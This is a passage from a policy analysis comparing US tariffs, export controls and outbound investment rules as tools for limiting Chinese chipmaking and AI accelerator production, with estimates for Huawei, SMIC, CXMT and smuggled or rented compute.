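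YMTC is in a similar position. It has made a steady profit only since 2024 and has invested 96.39 billion yuan in factories and equipment to date, according to it-daily's *Ambitious growth plans ahead of IPO*. TrendForce reports that it made a profit of 33.38 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 alone. YMTC's parent wants another 33 billion yuan from investors, 20.8 billion for production lines and 12.2 billion for research and development, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese memory chipmaker YMTC parent files for $4.9 billion IPO* (2026).

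Hua Hong is smaller and more exposed. Quartr's *Hua Hong Semiconductor (1347) Q3 2025 earnings summary* puts expected 2026 spending on one of its factories at $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion. The company's quarterly revenue is only about $1 billion, so losing a tenth of its sales could delay an expansion. But Hua Hong concentrates on products such as microcontrollers and power chips, so a delay would do little to slow Chinese production of AI accelerators.

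### What older production lines teach

Losing customers could also give Chinese chipmakers less practice. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers raise the yield (the share of chips that work) by finding and fixing faults over many production runs.

A standard way to model this is to assume that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past output doubles. If the saving is 20%, a company whose total output is smaller by a fraction L has unit costs higher by a factor of

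(1 − L)^(log₂ 0.8).

For L = 5%, this is 0.95^(−0.32) ≈ 1.017, so costs would be about 1.7% higher. The 20% is an assumption, and the true effect would be smaller for some time because SMIC keeps the experience it already has. More importantly, the formula describes practice at making the same kind of chip, and AI processors would benefit only from the practice that carries over to them.

How much older chip production helps Chinese foundries make AI chips depends on the production line. About 23% of SMIC's wafer revenue comes from 8-inch wafers, and the lines that process them can't switch to AI chips because advanced processors need 12-inch wafers. A 28-nanometre line is much closer to what AI chips require. It uses immersion lithography, which projects light through a film of water. Chinese foundries without the most advanced machines use the same method to make 7-nanometre chips, exposing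 each layer several times to produce finer patterns. Engineers on a 28-nanometre line learn to run and maintain similar machines, but they don't learn to align repeated exposures accurately enough for a large AI processor.

SMIC's record suggests that experience with older chips isn't enough to make advanced ones efficiently. It shipped the equivalent of 9.7 million 8-inch wafers in 2025, so it should have plenty of that experience, yet Tung says that its 7-nanometre process still has low yields and high costs.

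A tariff could backfire because foundational and advanced chips share some machines. If SMIC lost 28-nanometre orders and couldn't replace them, it could move some of its lithography machines to advanced production. This may not happen often, because SMIC would still need other equipment that export controls restrict. But a drop in foundational chip output wouldn't necessarily reduce AI chip output.

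Foundational chips also support AI more directly, because servers need them to manage power and control memory. Zhao said that demand for these products grew faster than SMIC had expected. The company has also set up a research institute for advanced packaging, the technology that joins a processor to its HBM. World Journal's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍* describes SMIC's long-term strategy as building on mature processes while seeking a breakthrough in packaging. These are the strongest links between SMIC's older lines and AI, and an American tariff would barely affect them because the customers are largely Chinese.

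### From ordinary memory to HBM

The overlap is greater in memory, since HBM is made of DRAM. Every improvement in CXMT's ordinary DRAM gives it better chips to stack. It must then thin those chips, connect them vertically and discard any stack with a faulty layer. Making ordinary DRAM gives it little practice at these steps. YMTC has some of these skills because it bonds two wafers together to make flash memory. Its subsidiary XMC also works on 3D integration, according to Yicai's *Chinese Flash Memory Giant YMTC Starts Shanghai IPO Preparations*.

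CXMT doesn't seem to be holding back on HBM for lack of money. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT closes up 466 percent in Shanghai debut with no HBM project* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus assigns 29.5 billion yuan to wafer lines, upgrades and research on new DRAM, with no project dedicated to HBM. CXMT may still pay for HBM from the rest of the money it raised, or from its profits. But a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. With ordinary memory so expensive, CXMT gives up a lot of easy revenue on every wafer it uses for HBM.

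A tariff on ordinary Chinese memory would reduce CXMT's revenue from it, making HBM more attractive by comparison. The effect is probably tiny, because so little of CXMT's memory reaches the United States, but it shows that hurting a company's main business needn't slow its AI work.

### Did equipment controls push China towards older chips?

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of equipment for making advanced chips, which for processors meant roughly 16 nanometres and below. Chinese companies could still buy most machines for older processes, and the state still wanted to build a chip industry, so it would make sense for a larger share of investment to go into foundational chips.

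SMIC's spending fits this explanation. A month after the controls, SMIC (2022) raised its capital spending plan for the year from $5 billion to $6.6 billion. Its capital spending grew from $4.1 billion in 2021 to $7.6 billion in 2023, and SMIC says that most of its 2025 spending went on expanding capacity. The seven research projects named in its latest annual report involve 28-nanometre or older processes. But that list can't be complete, because SMIC also has a 7-nanometre process, and a company under sanctions has good reason not to disclose its advanced work.

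The controls most likely strengthened a shift that Chinese demand and state plans had already started. Before the new rules, SMIC already planned to spend much more in 2022 than it had in 2021, though some of the increase may have been for stockpiling machines. China's share of chips in the 28 to 65 nanometre range also began rising before October 2022, and companies must have planned many of those factories during the chip shortage of 2021 or earlier. But the United States had put SMIC on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2020, so the pressure on its advanced work also began before 2022.

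If so, a tariff would complement the controls in one respect, by making it harder to sell American customers the cheap foundational chips whose supply the controls may have increased.

The controls would also help to stop a tariff from backfiring, which it could do by pushing Chinese investment towards the advanced chips that Washington most wants to hold back. Suppose a Chinese state fund expects to earn 8% on a foundational chip factory and 6% on an advanced one. If a tariff reduced the first return to 5%, the fund would do better to invest in advanced chips, perhaps including AI accelerators. Equipment controls make that switch harder, because the fund can't easily buy the machines.

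This protection will weaken as Chinese toolmakers improve, and factories making foundational chips help them improve. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says in the Global Times report on SMIC's results that its lithography machines have helped Chinese factories produce more than 10 million wafers. These are dry machines, which suit older processes, but their use in factories gives the company experience it can use to develop better ones. Over a decade, this may be the most important way that foundational chips support Chinese AI. A tariff could weaken this support only by leaving those factories with much less work, and at current levels of Chinese demand, they wouldn't lose that much work if they lost their American-bound orders.

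## Export controls compared with tariffs

An American tariff can only reduce what Chinese chipmakers earn. Export controls restrict what they and their customers can buy, including AI accelerators, HBM and chipmaking equipment. The controls therefore put much more direct pressure on Chinese AI development, but they also cost American companies sales and leave Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators, with less foreign competition at home.

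### How the controls work

The present system began in October 2022, when BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. One test in the rules was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. BIS dropped that test a year later in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip now generally needs a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, and the H200's is 15,832. A second test measures performance relative to the chip's area, so that companies can't get round the limit by combining many small chips.

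*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) revised the export rules for chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more types of equipment to the controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). As a result, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can't sell HBM to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

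The United States can restrict sales by the two South Korean companies through its foreign direct product rules, which cover items made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some. SK Hynix may therefore need an American licence to ship memory from South Korea to Shanghai.

Export law also has a rule for American parts inside foreign products. For most destinations, a foreign product escapes the controls if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value so, as with a component tariff, someone has to value the parts. BIS's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres does not require this valuation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule has no minimum share, so a covered accelerator remains controlled after a manufacturer builds it into a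 foreign server.

The government also has to stop Chinese designers from ordering accelerators from foreign factories. According to the research institute Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted accelerator unless they have good evidence otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said this would help them check their customers. Only a few foundries can make such chips, so the bureau has far fewer companies to supervise than Customs and Border Protection would under a component tariff.

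### Setting a price or setting a quantity

A tariff sets a price and buyers decide how many chips to take, whereas a licence limit sets the number of chips and the price adjusts. If officials knew how many accelerators Chinese companies would buy at every price, they could get the same result with either policy.

Suppose officials expect Chinese companies' annual demand for accelerators to be 1,000,000 − 20P, where P is the price in dollars. At $30,000, the companies would buy 400,000. A 25% duty that the seller passes on in full would raise the price to $37,500 and cut purchases to 250,000, as would a licence limit of 250,000. If the forecast is wrong, the duty and the limit would have different effects.

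| Actual demand | Chips sold with no restriction | With a 25% duty | With a limit of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 lower at every price | 200,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| As expected | 400,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 400,000 higher at every price | 800,000 | 650,000 | 250,000 |

With high demand, the duty would have to be 92% to keep sales at 250,000 chips. With low demand, the limit has no effect because buyers want fewer chips than it allows. Something similar happened with the H200 in 2026, when Beijing's reluctance kept Nvidia's shipments well below what its licences permitted.

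The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the choice between a charge and a limit in 1974. Suppose the price buyers will pay falls steadily with each additional chip, while the harm from one more chip rises steadily. A tariff gives the better expected result if the price falls faster than the harm from one more chip rises, and a limit does if that harm rises faster. If every chip does about the same harm, a fixed charge per chip can reflect it. If the harm rises steeply once China has enough chips to train the largest models, a mistake about demand could do great damage, and a limit is safer. Weitzman's result counts the buyers' gains as a benefit, which Washington may not want to do for Chinese AI companies. Leaving those gains out would usually favour a stricter policy with either tool.

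A tariff also raises money for the government, while an export limit raises sellers' income. In the high-demand case, a limit of 250,000 chips would raise the price to $57,500. The extra $27,500 per chip, or $6.9 billion in total, would go to Nvidia or to resellers. The government could try to collect it by auctioning licences, but the bans on export taxes and licence fees would be legal obstacles.

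### What a determined buyer would pay

A Chinese company will pay a tariff on an H200 as long as the chip is still better value than the alternatives. One alternative, Huawei's Ascend 950DT, is due in the last quarter of 2026 and should perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half as many as an H200. Its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the H200's 4,800.

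Epoch AI assumed that the 950DT would cost about $20,000. By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The duty at which a $30,000 H200 stops being better value is

t = (H200 performance ÷ 950DT performance) × (950DT price ÷ H200 price) − 1.

| Price of the 950DT | Break-even duty, by operations per second | Break-even duty, by memory bandwidth |
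|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 32% | None, because the 950DT is already better value |
| $37,000 | 144% | 48% |

At Huawei's higher price, a 25% duty wouldn't make its chip better value on either measure. The comparison leaves out electricity, servers and software, and including Nvidia's better software would raise the break-even rates. Huawei's price rose largely because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce, and American controls help keep it scarce in China. Restricting HBM therefore makes Chinese companies willing to pay a higher tariff on American accelerators.

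### How many accelerators China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia sells 5.9 million of its own. Epoch calculated the 2026 figure by estimating how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory could supply.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary low-power memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
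| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of these chips would use Chinese HBM. Half would have no HBM, which leaves the 950PR with half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C.

Epoch compares chips of different power by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's TPP by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

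The 750,000 figure comes from a press report about Huawei's plans, so half of the estimate depends on Huawei meeting its target. Shipments so far make that plausible. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*, a Vietnamese news report, says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 a year earlier, though it gives no clear source.

China has other suppliers besides Huawei. By the same report's figures, Huawei had 28% of the Chinese market and Nvidia 34%, which leaves 38% for other suppliers. Even if all of those other chips were Chinese and as powerful as Huawei's, China's total output for 2026 would be only about 9% of Nvidia's.

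### Yield and the memory shortage

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's new processors, doesn't publish the yield of its advanced processes, but Huawei's designs give some indication of it. The 910C had two pieces of processor silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while those in the 950 are about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them to improve yield.

A simple model shows why this would help. If defects fall randomly, the share of working chips is

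Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger chips would work and 45% of the smaller ones. SMIC also fits only 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation. To match Nvidia's transistor count, Huawei needs about twice the area, and larger chips fail more often.

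For now, though, HBM is the tighter limit. In late November Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese company could yet make it in volume, though CXMT was reportedly doing early production runs of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM. Some Chinese chipmakers buy HBM on the grey market at several times the normal price, according to The Standard. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected in 2025 that CXMT would make 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. That range is close to Epoch's figure for chips with Chinese HBM.

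Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026 but will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Export controls on HBM are probably having their greatest effect now. Later, the limits on advanced lithography machines should matter more, because they keep Huawei's processors weaker.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The low end is close to what Epoch AI could trace through indictments and investigative reporting, and the rest allows for undetected smuggling.

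China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling, although customs records often differ for innocent reasons. An earlier study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considered the data unreliable.

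Smuggling makes a quantity limit work something like a very high tariff, except that smugglers collect the extra money. Some Chinese companies still get chips, but they get fewer for their money and can't count on the manufacturer for repairs.

### Renting computing power abroad

Chinese companies can also train models on accelerators they rent in other countries. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were for a company based in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not clearly cover cases where Chinese companies only rented the chips' computing power, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve these companies.

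*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount of US cloud compute that China rents at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish these figures. The upper end is close to half of all the advanced AI computing power sold since 2022.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to stop most of this. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies from China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes with a combined total of more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 758 H200s. Data centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online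 shops and social media show their users.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that exporters already needed licences for about 40 countries.

BIS may struggle to defend the rule in court. It previously advised companies that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations, because the provider doesn't send any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient. BIS now argues that the 2023 rule already banned these rentals. Enforcement will also be difficult, since a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary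 or split its work among unconnected data centres below the threshold.

### Chinese models as evidence

Chinese developers' choice of chips suggests that Huawei hasn't replaced Nvidia for the most demanding work. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek and other leading companies still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run finished models. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* partly attributes this preference to bugs and poor documentation in Chinese chip software. DeepSeek is planning a data centre with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, half the number Epoch estimates will be made in 2026.

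The quality of Chinese models is weaker evidence. China and the United States both have companies that publish their models' weights and companies that keep them private. Commentators still often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between the two countries, because many Chinese developers publish their weights while the leading American companies mostly don't. A fair test would compare each country's best model, open or closed, on the same tasks and on the same date.

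Even that comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the controls. A Chinese company could have trained its model on rented or smuggled chips, or on Nvidia chips it bought legally. It may also have found a more efficient training method. A shortage of computing power can limit how many experiments a company runs and how many customers it serves, and its best model's test scores may not reflect either limit.

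### Have the controls delayed China or helped Huawei?

The evidence for delay is strongest in hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares Huawei's published plans with those of an American competitor. The best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and the plans imply that the gap will grow to seventeen times by 2027. Huawei also planned a 2026 chip less powerful than its existing best. A shortage of TSMC's processors that forced Huawei to rely on SMIC would explain this, though Huawei may also have wanted a cheaper chip for running models.

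Critics argue that the controls have given Chinese companies a protected market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects those two companies to dominate Chinese AI servers as Nvidia retreats. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that Chinese chips will take 90% of the market. Observers quoted by the state-run Global Times say the shift to Chinese chips is now irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes the controls.

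Both sides can be right, because Huawei can win most of the Chinese market while Chinese companies as a whole have less computing power than they want. The price increases of 20% to 50% in two months suggest that Chinese chipmakers can't meet the demand that Nvidia left behind.

The controls on accelerators help Huawei much as a Chinese import tariff would, by removing a stronger competitor. The controls on equipment and HBM limit how many chips Huawei can make for its new customers. If Washington relaxed only the equipment and HBM controls, Huawei would keep its protected market and gain the means to supply it. SemiAnalysis suggests approving more powerful American chips for sale only once China can make equivalents in large numbers, according to The Decoder.

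The loss to American companies is hard to measure. The Standard puts the Chinese AI chip market at $50 billion, but Nvidia wouldn't have won all of it, and Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200. While accelerators are scarce, Nvidia can sell the chips elsewhere. The think tank IFP argues that, if factories can't increase production, chips sold to China leave fewer for American buyers. The lost revenue will grow if the shortage ends and Chinese developers have become used to Huawei's software.

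### What would have happened without them

China would have tried to replace American chips even without the 2022 export controls. Beijing's plans for a domestic chip industry are much older than the controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes Gerard DiPippo of RAND, who expects China's national and local governments to keep supporting high-tech companies even if the economy remains weak.

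But without any American restrictions, Huawei could have ordered its processors from TSMC and bought HBM from South Korea. It would probably have made better accelerators, while SMIC and CXMT would have had less reason to learn to make those parts. Chinese AI companies could also have bought Nvidia's best chips. Less than 4% of Nvidia's output would have matched everything Huawei will make in 2026, and they would very likely have bought more than that.

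That comparison exaggerates the loss, because Chinese companies also smuggled and rented computing power. If the lowest rental estimates are right, the controls have still deprived them of a lot of computing power. If the highest are right, they have been renting ten times as much computing power as Huawei will produce this year, and until November 2026 the controls may mainly have changed where the servers were. The evidence suggests that the controls have substantially delayed Chinese chip production, but the delay to Chinese AI models could be anywhere from modest to large.

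### Cost, speed, evasion and reversal

| | Tariff | Export control |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually importers and their customers, while the government collects revenue | Sellers that lose sales and buyers that pay scarcity prices |
| Speed | The duty can start within a day, but supply chains take years to move | Sales can stop within days, but stockpiles delay the effect |
| Evasion | False values, origins or part counts | Smuggling, front companies and remote access |
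| Reversal | Easy to repeal, though new factories may remain | Easy to repeal, but exported chips stay abroad and new rivals may remain |

BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A control can take much longer to affect Chinese production. Huawei stockpiled Samsung HBM before the December 2024 control, and Epoch AI assumes that the company will finish using that stockpile in 2026. A tariff on Chinese foundational chips would take longer still to have an effect, because manufacturers would wait until they next redesigned a product to replace the chips.

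Evading an export control can also be far more profitable than evading a tariff. An importer who evaded a 25% duty on a $300,000 H200 server would save $75,000. Someone who smuggled the same server into mainland China could sell it for about $900,000 at October 2026 prices, a gain of $600,000. To deter violations, BIS therefore needs to be more likely than CBP to catch them, or to impose much heavier penalties, though it has far fewer companies to watch.

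Repealing an export control doesn't undo its effects. If Washington lifted every restriction tomorrow, Huawei would keep the customers it has gained, and CXMT would keep its experience with HBM. Relaxing a control is also hard to reverse. If the United States sold China a million accelerators and then reinstated the control, those chips would keep working for years. A government that lowers a tariff by mistake loses some revenue and perhaps some factories, but it can restore the tariff the next day.

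The two tools can also support each other. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. For example, Washington could put a tariff on Malaysian electronics if Malaysia ignored chip smuggling. That tariff would penalize a government that wants access to the American market, so it would be more likely to affect China's supply of accelerators than a duty on the accelerators themselves.

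## Outbound investment restrictions compared with tariffs and export controls

Outbound investment restrictions are meant to stop American investors from funding Chinese companies that design their own AI accelerators. Export controls stop those companies from buying Nvidia's best accelerators, but they don't restrict the investment.

### Who the Treasury programme covers

President Biden ordered the outbound investment programme in August 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) apply to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. An American company must also report certain deals made by foreign companies it controls, and take all reasonable steps to prevent banned ones.

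The rules cover investments in companies that do specified work on chips, quantum technology or AI and are either from China, Hong Kong or Macau or at least half owned by people or companies from there. A holding company can also count if more than half of its revenue, profit or spending is tied to such a business.

Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) lists the kinds of deal the programme covers, which include buying shares, lending money that can convert into shares, setting up a new business in China, and entering a joint venture. Investing in a foreign fund also counts if the investor knows the fund is likely to invest in a covered company.

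Investors can't make a banned deal, but they can make a notifiable one and must report it within 30 days of completing it. Treasury doesn't approve deals in advance, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security must approve export licences before goods are shipped.

The main exception is for publicly traded shares. An American pension fund can generally buy shares in a listed Chinese AI company, but a separate sanctions list bars Americans from buying shares in some companies, including SMIC. Other exceptions cover American-registered investment funds, some passive stakes in private funds, and buyouts of Chinese owners. According to National Law Review, an investor loses the exception if it gets more than the standard protections for minority shareholders. Treasury can also exempt a deal it considers to be in the national interest.

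### The limits for chips and AI models

The rule bans investment in companies that design accelerators above the main export-control limits, make chip-design software, or make certain chipmaking equipment. It also bans investment in factories that make processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, DRAM at 18 nanometres and below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. The ban extends to advanced packaging and the most powerful supercomputers.

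Investors in other chip companies only have to notify Treasury, unless the company is on a blacklist such as the Entity List. An American fund could therefore help pay for a new 28-nanometre factory in China as long as it filed a notice. A US component tariff on foundational chips would tax the products of factories that Americans could still legally finance.

The rule bans investment in companies that develop AI systems for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA). Investors must notify Treasury if the model falls below these limits but was trained with more than 10²³ operations. Some uses, such as controlling robots, require notification regardless of the model's size.

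About 10,000 H200s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take a month to perform 10²⁵ operations and about seven hours to reach the notification threshold.

### The law of December 2025

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. Steptoe notes that it gives the programme its own basis in statute. The programme had rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke at any time. That order was issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Supreme Court later held doesn't authorise tariffs, but the ruling didn't concern investment bans. The COINS Act will expire after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to Military.com's *COINS Act* (2026).

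The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies, and lets Treasury add others. It also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the covered countries, along with Venezuela while the Maduro government remained in power. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that these changes had no immediate effect because Treasury first had to write new rules.

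Congress authorised up to $150 million to run the programme. Treasury's budget request at the time was for less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

### The rules proposed in October 2026

Treasury proposed the new rules on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. The act requires final rules by 13 March 2027. In early December 2026, the January 2025 rules were still in force.

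The biggest change is that Treasury would ban covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system. The proposal uses the term "super intelligence system" for AI systems because a September executive order directed agencies to use it.

| Computing power used to train the company's largest model | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Banned | Banned |
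| Between 10²³ and 10²⁵ | Notify Treasury | Banned |
| Less than 10²³ | No duty, unless the system's use triggers one | Banned |

Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that a company would count as a developer if it built a product that extends another company's model, though there is an exception for using an off-the-shelf system internally. The ban could therefore cover a small Chinese company that sells a homework app built on someone else's model.

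For chips, the proposal would add bans on investment in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and in equipment for deep ultraviolet lithography, the older kind that Chinese foundries use for most of their chips. The HBM ban may add less than it appears to, because the current ban on advanced packaging already covers the method memory makers use to connect the stacked chips. Deals in foundational chips would mostly remain notifiable. But WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) reports that a notifiable deal would be banned if the target were on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

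Treasury also proposed banning many biotechnology investments. To reduce the burden on investors, it would exempt notifiable deals under $50,000 from reporting and offer non-binding advice on whether a deal is allowed, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

### A $20 million stake in a chip designer

Suppose an American venture capital fund offers $20 million for 10% of a Chinese chip designer and a seat on its board. The designer's accelerator performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 8,000. Because that exceeds the export-control limit of 4,800, the current rule bans the deal.

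If the chip performed only 250 trillion operations per second, its TPP would be 2,000, and the second export-control test would apply. Under that test, a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also over the limit if its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. If the chip's area were 400 square millimetres, the result would be 5, and the fund could invest but would have to notify Treasury. If the area were 300 square millimetres, the result would be 6.7, and the deal would be banned.

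The fund has to work out for itself whether a company is covered, because Treasury publishes no list. It must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and the regulation treats evasive answers as a warning sign (WilmerHale, 2024). An investor can do this more easily than an importer can trace the chips in a router, because the investor negotiates directly with the company and can refuse to pay until it gets an answer.

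If the fund went ahead with a banned deal, the civil penalty could be twice the value of the transaction, or $40 million, and Treasury could force it to sell the stake.

The loss to the designer depends on how much of the American contribution it can replace. Treasury argues that American investors also bring management help, contacts with other investors and skilled workers, access to markets, and a reputation that attracts more money. Suppose a Chinese state fund replaces $18 million of the $20 million, leaving the designer $2 million short. If the American fund's involvement would have attracted another $30 million from investors who now stay away, the designer loses $32 million in total. It also loses a board member who might have helped it hire experienced engineers or avoid an expensive mistake.

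Good advice does little, though, for a chip designer that can't get its chips made. An American board member couldn't get it HBM from South Korea or have TSMC make its advanced processors, because export controls block both. Outside help probably matters more to an AI software company, which depends more on its people and customers and less on restricted parts.

A component tariff would not affect this designer if it had no sales in the United States, whereas an investment ban can affect a company before it has sold anything.

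### American investment before and after the rule

The best figures on earlier investment come from *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, by Weinstein and Luong (2023) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They counted 401 deals with American investors from 2015 to 2021, about 17% of all investment deals in Chinese AI companies. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of the money that Chinese AI companies raised. That total includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same deals, so the American contribution was smaller, but Weinstein and Luong couldn't establish by how much.

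These percentages imply that deals with an American investor were, on average, nearly three times as large as those without one. This could be because American investors attract other money or because they preferred companies that were already doing well. The figures can't separate the two explanations.

Well before the Treasury rule, venture capital deals in China involving American investors fell 70%, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook figures that Reuters published in August 2023. The figures cover every industry, not just AI and chips. Rising interest rates reduced venture investment worldwide that year. Beijing had also cracked down on its technology companies and made it harder for them to list abroad, which is how many foreign investors expected to get their money back.

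Some investors may also have left because they expected Washington to act. If so, the policy had some effect before it became law, which a comparison of 2024 with 2025 would miss. But it would be wrong to credit the rule with the whole fall since 2021.

There is little evidence from after the rule took effect. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, so some American investment in Chinese chips and AI continued. The count excludes deals that investors abandoned because of the ban, exempt purchases of listed shares, and deals that investors failed to report.

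Treasury's first penalty was a $200,000 fine against Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, for not reporting one of those deals. In April 2025 a Chinese fund owned by Amidi put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program*, officials found the deal through their own monitoring, and the investment appears to have been legal. So Treasury can detect at least some small deals, but one case is little evidence of how many it misses.

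### Who else would supply the money

Chinese companies have many sources of money besides American investors. China's third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). CXMT's share sale in July 2026 raised almost as much as all the 2022 venture deals in China that involved American investors. DeepSeek used money from High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, rather than American venture capital to develop the models that made it famous.

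The rule does not bind other foreign investors either. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that a fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had invested in Zhipu, one of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors.

These sources aren't perfect substitutes for American investment. A state fund may favour established companies or want a factory in a particular city, which doesn't help a start-up with an unproven design. Losing American investors probably harms such start-ups the most. Large chipmakers such as SMIC and CXMT, which have the most influence on how many AI chips China can produce, are the least likely to need American investors.

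### Should the rule be wider?

Treasury's case for banning all AI investment is that computing power no longer identifies the models that matter. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, supports this. According to the company's technical report, the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a short piece of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the ban's threshold. An American could therefore have bought a stake in DeepSeek, one of China's strongest AI developers, and only had to report it, provided that no other part of the ban applied.

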